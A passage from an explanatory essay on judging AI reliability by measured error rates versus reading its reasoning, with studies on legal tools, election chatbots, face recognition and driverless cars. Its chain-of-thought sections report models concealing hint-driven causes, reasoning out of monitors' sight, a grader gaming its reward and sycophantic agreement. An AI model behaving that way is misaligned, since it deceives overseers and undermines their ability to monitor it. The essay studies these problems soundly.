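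Describing a process very narrowly can make nonsense look reliable. Conee and Feldman imagine that a certain number of tiny notches on a leaf occurs only on elms. Smith recognises the pattern because she knows about elms. Jones counts the notches, divides by his "tree number", six, and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If the process is "seeing exactly these notches and believing that the tree is an elm", Jones is as reliable as Smith. If it is described more broadly, for example as "identifying trees by numerology", he is very unreliable.

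The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021) describes several replies, some of which draw on psychology. Jack Lyons would describe the complete mental procedure behind a belief and the conditions that systematically affect it, such as the lighting. James Beebe would use the broadest group of cases that follow the same procedure and can't be divided into more and less reliable ones. Critics say Beebe's rule either fails to pick out a single group or makes the group so narrow that "reliable" just means "true".

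Others rely on common sense. Erik Olsson points out that people tend to choose the same middle level of description, calling an animal a dog rather than a mammal or a Labrador. When Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, the viewers largely agreed on how to describe what the characters had done. Their estimates of each method's reliability also correlated with their judgements about whether the character's belief was justified. This suggests that people share a way of describing processes, but a shared description could hide an important difference. For example, most people would say that the legal-aid tool "reads the file", whether the file is a clean letter or a smudged scan.

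A third group replies that other theories share reliabilism's problem. Bishop argues that it affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who defends a belief by citing the reliability of their reasoning has to choose a description of that reasoning. Goldman later added that people routinely judge processes reliable without describing them exactly. Someone who watches a basketball player sink more than 80 percent of her shots can tell that her technique works without knowing which details of her grip or aim matter.

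The last reply is enough for many practical purposes. The office only needs a group of files similar enough for the decision at hand, not a theory that covers every belief. Under Beebe's rule, it also has a sensible goal: to keep dividing the files as long as the division separates higher error rates from lower ones. But the office can't always tell when to stop. With two errors in 12 Spanish scans, the apparent difference from other long files could easily be due to chance. A basketball fan has a similar problem if the player has taken only three shots from the far corner.

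### Can group statistics settle an individual case?

Some lawyers object to the whole approach, arguing that a court must decide what happened to one person and that facts about a group can't establish this. Legal scholars call reasoning from a group to one of its members group-to-individual inference, and Lau and Biedermann cite a 2014 law review article by David Faigman and colleagues on how difficult it is. Lau and Biedermann add the analogy that nobody would accept an appeal court upholding a ruling because higher courts rarely reversed that judge, since the court is expected to read the ruling.

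The gatecrasher paradox strengthens the objection. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, and have no other evidence. It is more likely than not that he didn't pay, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil case, but most people think it would be wrong to hold him liable. The organisers could make the same case against each of the 499 people who did pay.

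The puzzle is a strong objection to deciding cases on base rates alone, but a weaker one to using error rates, because an error rate can apply to evidence about the particular case. When the tool reports a deadline in a tenant's file, its answer depends on that file and would probably have been different if the file had contained no deadline. The answer is therefore evidence about this tenant, and the error rate helps the lawyer decide how much weight to give it. A fingerprint identification is likewise evidence about a particular pair of prints, but the case against the spectator doesn't depend on anything he did.

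Some AI outputs fall between these examples, such as the scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Courts in some American states have used the scores in sentencing. Each score depends on the defendant's answers and criminal record, but it is an estimate based on what similar people did. Lau and Biedermann quote a guide in which the program's maker describes risk assessment as "not about prediction at the individual level" and expects staff to disagree with about 10 percent of the scores. A low error rate would show that COMPAS sorts groups well, but not that a particular defendant will reoffend. A judge would still have to decide whether it is fair to punish someone for resembling people who did.

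Those who demand individual evidence can't avoid group statistics entirely. If the lawyer reads the file herself, she is using another method with its own error rate, because she will also overlook some deadlines. An examiner who is sure about one fingerprint is relying on an ability that only tests on many prints can confirm. Lau and Biedermann accept this, and offer nearest neighbours to supplement overall error rates, not to replace them.

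But the objectors are right that an average is a poor reason to ignore what someone can find out about a particular case. A 2.5 percent error rate might be good enough for a short typed letter that nobody has time to reread. When the file is a long Spanish scan, the lawyer knows that the tool got two of 12 similar files wrong. She has the file on her desk, and she should read it if her client could lose a home.

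## Can reading an AI's reasoning replace a measured error rate?

The lawyer can check one summary by reading the whole file, but that takes as long as doing the work herself. Many AI systems write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reading those steps seems quicker. The steps can expose faults that a correct answer hides, but readers miss many of those faults, and the steps may leave out what produced the answer. If the steps look sound on a few dozen files, she may still feel that she understands how the tool works and no longer needs to know how often it fails.

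### Right answers from bad reasoning

Suppose the tool finds deadlines by taking the last date on a notice's first page. That date is always the deadline on the office's standard eviction notices, so every spot check of them passes. On a court order with a different layout, the tool would instead report the date the judge signed it. An accurate account of the tool's steps would reveal this shortcut, which checking answers on standard notices cannot do.

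Mathematics has well-documented examples of correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that sets up a wrong equation, solves it as x = −827, then gives the correct answer of 73 on the next line. When a question asks only for the sum of two numbers, a model can find the wrong pair and still give the right answer, since 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a test that compares only final answers may give full credit for this.

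*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mathematics graduate students graded AI solutions to 146 competition problems, marking the answer and the reasoning separately. The two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had both learned from rewards for correct final answers. They got 117 answers right, or 80 percent, but the graders judged the reasoning sound in only 58 cases. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers out of 31, none with sound reasoning.

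The graders failed any solution with a step that did not follow, including one that extended a pattern from a few small cases without proving that it continued. That is a fair standard for an olympiad, but such a pattern is still a better reason to believe an answer than a random guess.

A more recent physics study found far fewer lucky answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of those, the model later repaired the mistake, or the mistake concerned a side remark or was too small to change the result. Only two correct answers had no valid argument behind them. In one of these, the model was asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency.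 It correctly answered "lowers", but it had argued that the *amplitude* falls.

About 50 percent of correct answers had flawed reasoning in one study and 16 percent in the other, or 1 percent if only fatal flaws count. The second study used newer models and different questions. The rate also depends on what counts as a flaw, so anyone who quotes one should include the definition. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, did not count a plausible claim as false just because the model left out the proof.

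Proof competitions show how fast the models have improved. Graders mark the whole argument, so a lucky answer earns little credit. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena, the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5 percent on it. GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the following year's exam, after humans reviewed the grades. The improvement is too large to be chance, even though each exam has only six problems.

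The same models could still write convincing arguments for false statements. MathArena's researchers altered 87 statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked the models to prove them. GPT-5.5 claimed to have proved about 28 percent of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than 95 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, but the result is a reason not to judge a proof mainly by whether it sounds right.

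### How many flaws do readers find?

Reading someone's reasoning is harder than checking an answer, and readers agree less about it. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators scored the same 18 solutions. Any two annotators agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86 percent on whether the reasoning contained an error, and only 43 percent on which step first went wrong.

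Yeadon and colleagues then gave all 237 solutions to eight AI models and asked them to find errors without seeing the right answers. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 73 percent of the flawed solutions and 4 percent of the sound ones. DeepSeek-v4flash flagged 97 percent of the flawed solutions but also 92 percent of the sound ones. On average, the models flagged about half of the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer despite an error.

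Telling the models the right answer helped them a great deal when the solution's answer was wrong, because they could see the mismatch. It did not measurably help with the 24. The researchers also presented a solution's own wrong answer as the official one. Fable 5 had flagged 83 percent of these solutions when it saw no answer, but it flagged only 19 percent when it saw the false one. Once it had reason to believe the conclusion, it passed arguments it had previously rejected. Lawyers might not react as strongly, but judging the steps before finding out whether the answer is right is an easy precaution.

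These numbers also show how reading could produce an error rate. Suppose Fable 5 reads a large new batch of similar physics solutions and flags 5 percent of them. If it catches 72.6 percent of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 3.9 percent of sound ones, the share *f* that is really flawed satisfies

0.05 = 0.726*f* + 0.039(1 − *f*)

which gives *f* = 1.6 percent, about a third of the share it flagged. But the calculation works only because somebody had already tested Fable 5 on solutions with known flaws, and that test was a black-box study of the reader. Without one, nobody can say whether 5 percent is too high or too low. Even then, 1.6 percent would be the rate of flawed reasoning, which can differ from the rate of wrong answers.

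Reading the reasoning can also catch mistakes in the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 of the physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers wrong or physically defective. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports flaws in all six physics benchmarks its experts audited, including many cases where the key was wrong and the model's answer was right. It concludes that the published scores substantially understate what the models can do.

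The legal-aid office should expect some of this in its own test. When the tool disagrees with the two lawyers who prepared the answers, the office should read the tool's steps before marking it wrong. It should also recheck a random sample of the files where the tool and both lawyers agreed. If it corrects the key only after disagreements, it will mostly find mistakes whose correction raises the tool's score.

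### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

Developers have faced a similar choice in training. They can reward a model for reaching the right answer (outcome supervision) or for each sound step (process supervision). A 2022 study of grade-school mathematics found that the two worked about equally well.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model scored them and picked the one with the highest score. One scoring model was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, and another was trained on about 800,000 individual steps that people had labelled. On a set of recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained scorer picked a solution with the right answer 72.9 percent of the time, against 63.8 percent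 for the answer-trained one. The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of feedback varied, and feedback on steps again produced the better scorer.

This is good evidence that feedback on steps can make a model more accurate. But the researchers had to measure outcomes, by counting correct final answers, to find out whether the feedback helped.

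For a while, developers mostly rewarded models for correct final answers rather than for correct steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, late 2025) described this as the conventional approach. It had taken models from poor to near-perfect results within a year on competitions that grade only the final answer, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) questioned on theoretical grounds whether feedback on steps was necessary. Yet models trained this way still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted bad ones. Later work such as *Beyond Correctness* (2025) combined rewards for answers with rewards for steps.

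Shao and colleagues went back to grading whole arguments. They trained a model to score proofs to match mathematicians' scores, but it could get full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while citing faults that didn't exist. So they trained another model to check that the reported faults were real. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the highest human score was 90.

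A buyer can learn something from how a vendor trained its model, but not an error rate. The legal-aid office can't infer from a model's step-by-step training on mathematics how often a tool overlooks a notice in a scanned file.

### Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. They cannot simply compare the two, because nobody can read the model's internal calculations like a text. The usual test plants a cause and looks for it in the reasoning:

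1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused those switches.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

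A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but in only 28.6 percent of the answers shown to users. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In the legal-aid office, the equivalent would be a pencilled note from an earlier adviser, "reply due 21 March?" The tool might adopt that date and write a calculation that arrives at it. A lawyer who skimmed the calculation would think the tool had confirmed the adviser's guess, and tidy writing would not help her notice that it hadn't. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on economics exam questions with and without a red herring. It found that the red herring damaged the substance of the reasoning but left the explanation coherent and the answers consistent.

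Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too harsh. A short explanation has to leave things out, so one that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In their experiments, the test classed at least 80 percent of the explanations as unfaithful. When they replaced those explanations with three dots and asked for the answer again, it changed more than a fifth of the time in many settings, and 60 percent of the time in one setting. The written steps had therefore influenced some of the answers.

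They also asked the models the same question repeatedly. With the professor's hint, one model's chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts rose to nearly 90 percent, while the other two models stayed below 50 percent. Repetition made little difference when the hints were hidden in the formatting.

Their objection is a good answer to the claim that written reasoning is mere decoration. It is less reassuring for the lawyer, because an explanation that omits the pencilled note leaves her unaware of it, whether the explanation is false or only incomplete. If she confirms every step and checks that no later document changes the period, the calculation supports the date regardless of how the tool reached it. Unfaithful steps mislead her when she takes some of them on trust, or when she uses them to predict what the tool will do with the next file.

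### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Models may also need written steps less than they used to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but called the opportunity fragile. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make such oversight possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected.

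Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was problems estimated to take about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) suggests why. The better a model becomes at predicting text in its initial training, the more it can work out without writing anything down, and some design changes have the same effect. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect written reasoning to become less useful for oversight as models grow more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence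 for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

The trend may not be inevitable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and it helped with all three. It is unclear whether developers will adopt it for their largest models.

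Adding 14 days to a date is far easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. A current model can probably do it without writing anything, so the steps it prints beside a deadline may have played no part in finding it. This doesn't affect the office's measured error rate, which depends only on whether the dates are correct.

### What white-box studies add

Fingerprint researchers run both black-box studies and what forensic scientists call white-box studies, which examine how people reach their conclusions. The research organisation Noblis, whose staff helped write the large fingerprint studies of 2011 and 2025, lists several white-box studies. Some compare the features that different examiners mark on the same print, or look at how much detail examiners want before they declare a match. One uses eye-tracking to study missed identifications and other errors.

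Such a study can suggest why an examiner missed a match, for example by showing that she never looked at the clearest part of the print. It does not by itself measure how often examiners miss matches. Researchers may deliberately choose difficult prints, and an explanation of 20 errors can be equally good whether they came from 200 comparisons or 200,000.

Measuring the error rate and reading the tool's reasoning work best together. In the office's hypothetical test, the tool missed 10 of 100 deadlines, an error rate of 10 percent. Suppose the lawyers read its steps for those ten files and find that in seven of them it stopped at the first notice and missed a second one further on. They would then know to rewrite the instructions and to include more files with two notices in the next test.

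Laboratories measure each step separately in what PCAST calls objective methods, such as the analysis of one person's DNA. This would be harder for the office to do with a language model. The model's operations are all exact arithmetic, but they don't correspond to decisions that a tester could mark right or wrong, such as choosing the correct notice. Its written steps do correspond to such decisions, but they are part of the model's output, and the answer may not have depended on them.

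The office can get closer to an objective method by dividing the job among separate programs. Scanning software turns the image into text, the language model picks out the notice that sets the deadline, and an ordinary program adds the days. Suppose the scanner reads the date correctly in 99 percent of files, the model picks the right notice in 94 percent, and the last program makes no mistakes. The first two steps then both succeed in 93 to 94 percent of files, depending on how often they fail on the same files. Staff can see that a better scanner would hardly help. But they still need a black-box test to measure the 94 percent, because choosing the notice is as much a matter of judgement as an examiner's decision.

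### Can people rely on a system that nobody understands?

Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, say yes, on certain conditions. They apply computational reliabilism, a relative of Goldman's theory, to software that compares faces and voices for the courts. In their view, people are justified in believing such a system's output if they have grounds for thinking it reliable, even if nobody can fully explain how it reached the result. They sort those grounds into three types of indicator:

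| Indicator | For face and voice comparison | For the legal-aid tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Tests of the algorithm, of its use in forensic work and of its use in the particular case | The office's measured error rates on its own files |
| Scientific | Faces and voices are known to carry identifying information | The file contains everything needed to work out the deadline |
| Societal | Experts are coming to agree on the methods, and trained, certified practitioners apply them | Other offices use the tool, and the staff have had training |

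They conclude that courts can justifiably rely on both kinds of comparison. They expect expert witnesses to rely mainly on the technical indicators, and judges and juries to rely more on the societal ones.

That division of labour is realistic, since few jurors can assess a validation study. It is also the weakest part of the proposal, because bitemark examiners had professional societies and certificates too. Trust therefore has to depend mostly on the technical indicators, chiefly a measured error rate.

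Other writers object that reliability is not all that matters. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, argue that accused people must have a real chance to contest the evidence against them, and that nobody can cross-examine a model. Winter, in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), thinks developers must not sacrifice accountability for more capable systems.

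If a council uses an AI system to decide who gets emergency housing and it turns a family down, knowing that the system is right 99 percent of the time doesn't help the family contest the decision. If they learn that it counted a grandmother's flat as available to them, they can show that she has sold it. This is a strong argument for giving reasons, whatever the error rate. But the family needs the real reason. If the flat appeared in the explanation but had no effect on the decision, they could prove it was sold and still be refused.

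Singh and Devi also point out that error rates can shift as a model, its data or its surroundings change. A track record may not show a new kind of failure until the harm is done. Inspection has an advantage here, because one file can be enough to reveal the failure. Suppose a new law extends the reply period for certain notices from 14 days to 21. A lawyer who knows the law and sees the tool add 14 days has found a fault that will recur in every such file. If those notices are rare, the overall error rate might rise by only half a percentage point, and the office would need thousands of new tests to detect the change.

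She would then know what to correct and which earlier summaries to reopen, but the office would have to run its test files again to learn whether the corrected tool still misses one deadline in ten for other reasons.

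## What error rates have been measured for AI systems?

The legal-aid office could skip much of this testing if someone had already published its tool's error rate on similar files. That is unlikely, because researchers have measured error rates for only a few kinds of AI work. The best of these studies resemble the fingerprint tests, but before relying on a result, a user still has to find out who chose the questions, what counted as a mistake and which version of the system was tested.

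### Legal research tools

The best-known error rates for legal AI are out of date. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. They wrote about 200 questions, some with false premises, put them to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, and graded the answers by hand. Williams calls the result a snapshot of a few products on one set of questions. It was a good reason to distrust those products at the time, but it is not an error rate for the versions on sale now.

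The study also shows that missing answers can make an error rate look low. Ask Practical Law AI was wrong on about 17 percent of the questions, as low a rate as any product in the study. But it gave incomplete responses to more than 60 percent, either refusing to answer or offering no support. It gave full answers to fewer than 40 percent, and more than two in five of those were wrong.

In a 2026 study, Williams, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well AI systems check legal citations. They inserted errors into the citations in legal briefs and recorded what each system flagged. The system that found the most errors caught 83 percent of them, but most of the citations it flagged were correct. The proportion of false alarms would be higher in an ordinary brief with fewer errors.

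The systems reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but were unreliable at detecting wrong page references and misstatements of what a case had decided. A lawyer could use such a system to decide which citations to check first, but would still need to read the cases before filing the brief, even if the system found no errors.

Other evidence about legal AI is harder to turn into an error rate. In one contract-law study, professors generally preferred AI answers to those written by other professors, but they were judging which answer would help students more, and nobody compared the answers with a known standard. A public database lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal matters. This count doesn't give an error rate because nobody knows how many documents lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, or how many false citations went unnoticed.

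### Chatbots and voting rules

Questions about voting suit a black-box study because election officials publish the right answers. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six AI models in June for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research nonprofit. They consulted election officials, wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, and compiled full answers from official sources before grading. An AI model then looked for likely faults in each response, and analysts made the final decision by hand.

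In English, 29 percent of the answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. The share ranged from 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 39 percent for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. When the researchers asked in Spanish, the share across all six models rose to 45 percent.

The researchers say the 12 percent of English answers that were outdated or inaccurate could have seriously misled a voter. That figure may be too low, because their grading guide counts an answer as "incomplete" if its core is right but a voter who follows it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The 29 percent figure seems more useful to someone who wants to vote.

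This error rate doesn't represent the whole country, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or a history of disputes, where they expected models to do worse. They also asked each question only once. GPT-5.5 gave about 16 flawed answers out of 150 in English, so even if the answers were independent, its error rate on such questions could be anywhere from roughly 6 to 17 percent.

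Another nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven consumer products with questions copied from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Its founder reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) that 13.9 percent of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Among the worst products, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

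Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), the company said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since de la Fuente and her co-authors give the same warning about the five models they accessed through developer interfaces. A tester could settle the question by asking the same questions through both interfaces in the same week and publishing both sets of answers.

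The month's results may combine answers from before and after a change, because Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) described stronger election safeguards on 14 October.

Anthropic (2026) had run its own tests, using more than 600 prompts about the midterms to see whether Claude searched the web when asked about the election. Searching makes a current answer more likely, but the tests didn't measure how often the answers were wrong. After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the company's safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. That is compatible with the nonprofit's finding, because a chatbot can give the wrong deadline and still link to the right website.

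The error rate can depend more on what counts as a failure than on which product is tested. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error. When the testers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90 percent of the election answers failed.

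| Test in 2026 | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, published in May | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| | An error, bias or poor sources | 90% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, June, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
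| | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Refusals also complicate the comparison because, like examiners' inconclusive answers, they can keep an error rate down without helping anyone. Gardner reports that 32 percent of the voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

The measured error rate also depends on which places are tested. For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and the chatbots often failed to give the congressional district for an address. Covering every county is a good way to find local failures, but an average over counties can differ greatly from the error rate voters encounter, because it gives Loving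 County, Texas, with fewer than 100 residents, the same weight as Los Angeles County, with about 10 million.

### Professional work graded by hand

Unlike the voting questions, much professional work has no short answer, and somebody has to read it closely to judge it. The research organisation Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, a 17-point difference between two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

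These percentages are the share of the grading rubric that a model completed, not the share of tasks it got right. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round, reports that the best models completed about two-thirds of the rubric. A report that meets 82 percent of the criteria can be useless if its main calculation is wrong, or need only ten minutes of editing if its faults are small.

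The number of tasks is also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11, including graphic design and short research articles. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, drawn at random from Epoch's work. A model that met the standard on none of them could still meet it up to 24 percent of the time, according to the zero-failure bound applied to successes instead of failures.

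Epoch's managers can reasonably conclude that AI should not yet do these tasks unsupervised. The result applies less to other employers, whose work and standards differ. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on data-centre analysis, so a firm with lower requirements might have accepted their work. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let a model grade itself.

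On another test of professional work, which covers law, finance, chip design and eight other fields, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored just 12 percent. They wanted a test at the frontier of what models can do, while Epoch used tasks that its staff do regularly. The legal-aid office can't infer from either the 12 percent or the 82 percent figure how often its tool will miss a deadline.

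### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition on a far larger scale, running developers' algorithms on official photographs of people whose identities it knows. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka searched a database of about 12 million people. With good portrait photographs, the most accurate algorithms failed in only about 0.2 percent of searches for people who were in the database.

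That is a false negative rate for clear pictures. Wrongful arrests come from false positives, often with much worse pictures. The NIST researchers warned that for at least a tenth of the images, true matches no longer stood out from false ones because of ageing or poor quality, so a person would have to decide.

Police investigators often ask the software for a list of the closest faces without setting a minimum score. The software then returns a list even when the culprit's photograph is not in the database, in which case every name on it is wrong. An officer who assumes that the culprit must be on the list makes the same mistake as the firearms examiners who assumed that a test packet must contain a match.

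Error rates also differ between groups. In a 2019 report on 189 algorithms, the same researchers found that false matches between two photographs were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The gap varied widely between algorithms, so a police force needs the results for the one it uses.

The case of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, shows what can happen after a face-recognition search. In 2020 police arrested him on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They had searched with a dim still from a security camera, and his old driving-licence photograph was only ninth on the list of candidates, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him. Police then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams even though she had only watched the video and had not seen the theft.

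Her choice was weak confirmation because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video, so anyone comparing faces with that video was likely to select him too. Checking where he was at the time would have provided evidence that didn't depend on his appearance. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

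In *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. It found that basic police work, such as checking alibis, would probably have cleared most of them before any arrest. This count cannot be converted into an error rate, because it is a minimum and nobody publishes the national number of searches. NIST's results suggest that good software can usually identify the person in a clear portrait, but they do not give the error rate of a process that starts with a blurred still and ends with an arrest.

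### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

This record comes from ordinary use, so nobody had to guess whether test questions resembled real ones. The cars log every mile, and an injury crash usually leaves damage, witnesses and a report. Federal rules also require companies to report certain crashes. The legal-aid office can likewise count its 10,000 summaries, but a missed deadline leaves no obvious sign, and the office may learn of it months later or never.

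The difficult part is comparing Waymo with human drivers. Nobody logs every mile that people drive, so analysts estimate the distance and take the crashes from police records. They have to compare similar roads, because city streets and rural highways have different crash rates, and allow for minor injuries that human drivers never report. Overestimating the number of unreported crashes makes Waymo look safer than it is, and underestimating it does the opposite.

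"Comparable" also needs a definition. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. That average is a fair comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the service, since those drivers use the city's roads. It is less useful to a careful, sober driver with a new car who is deciding whether to take a Waymo.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but a study with the insurer Swiss Re provides a partial check using different data. In 2024, researchers from the two companies compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars. Both figures favor Waymo, though claims depend partly on who was at fault, while the 82 percent covers any injury crash involving a Waymo.

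Even 270 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than the national average. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance. If no Waymo crash had killed anyone, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its death rate would still be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the national average.

A system with a good average can also do badly in particular conditions. Fortune reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. The company said no collisions or injuries resulted. The 82 percent figure is good evidence about the kinds of trips that make up most of the record, but much weaker evidence about roadworks on a freeway.

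### Testing with known samples

The office has no crash reports, so it has to create cases in which it will recognise a mistake. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) proposes a method borrowed from how chemists check their instruments. The tester gives an AI system a sample she has verified, then copies of it with one deliberate flaw each. This shows which flaws the system misses and whether it objects to sound work.

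Each sample gets its own conversation with three requests. The tester begins with a routine request for an evaluation. She then says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what. Finally, she asks for a line-by-line search for anything impossible or inconsistent.

Lavinda tested ChatGPT on results she had written for an undergraduate exercise on making adipic acid, a chemical used in nylon. ChatGPT noticed three of the five flaws when first asked and all five when asked again. At first it missed that the amount of an ingredient was given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. It calculated a yield of 51.2 percent and praised the product's purity. When challenged, it spotted the wrong unit but kept the same yield, although the correct one was about 55.5 percent. Tests therefore need to score finding an error and correcting it separately.

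The verified sample showed a drawback of the challenge. ChatGPT began all six replies to the second request by agreeing that the teaching assistant was or might be right, including its reply about the sound results. In that reply, it kept the correct calculation but added speculative doubts. A tester using only flawed samples would have seen the catch rate rise and missed this problem.

The demonstration was a single exploratory run. Lavinda tested each sample once, graded the 18 replies herself while knowing which samples were flawed, and could not tell which model the free version of ChatGPT was using. Catching three of five flaws is compatible with a true rate from 15 to 95 percent, and one sound sample is too few to estimate the false alarm rate. The method is worth copying, but the results are too uncertain to guide how much people rely on ChatGPT. A version useful to the legal-aid office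 would need dozens of verified summaries and a flawed copy of each, and some of the flaws would need to be omissions.

### How the tests compare

These studies differ on most of the points that matter in a black-box study:

| Test | Who ran it | Cases, including hard ones | Missing answers | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
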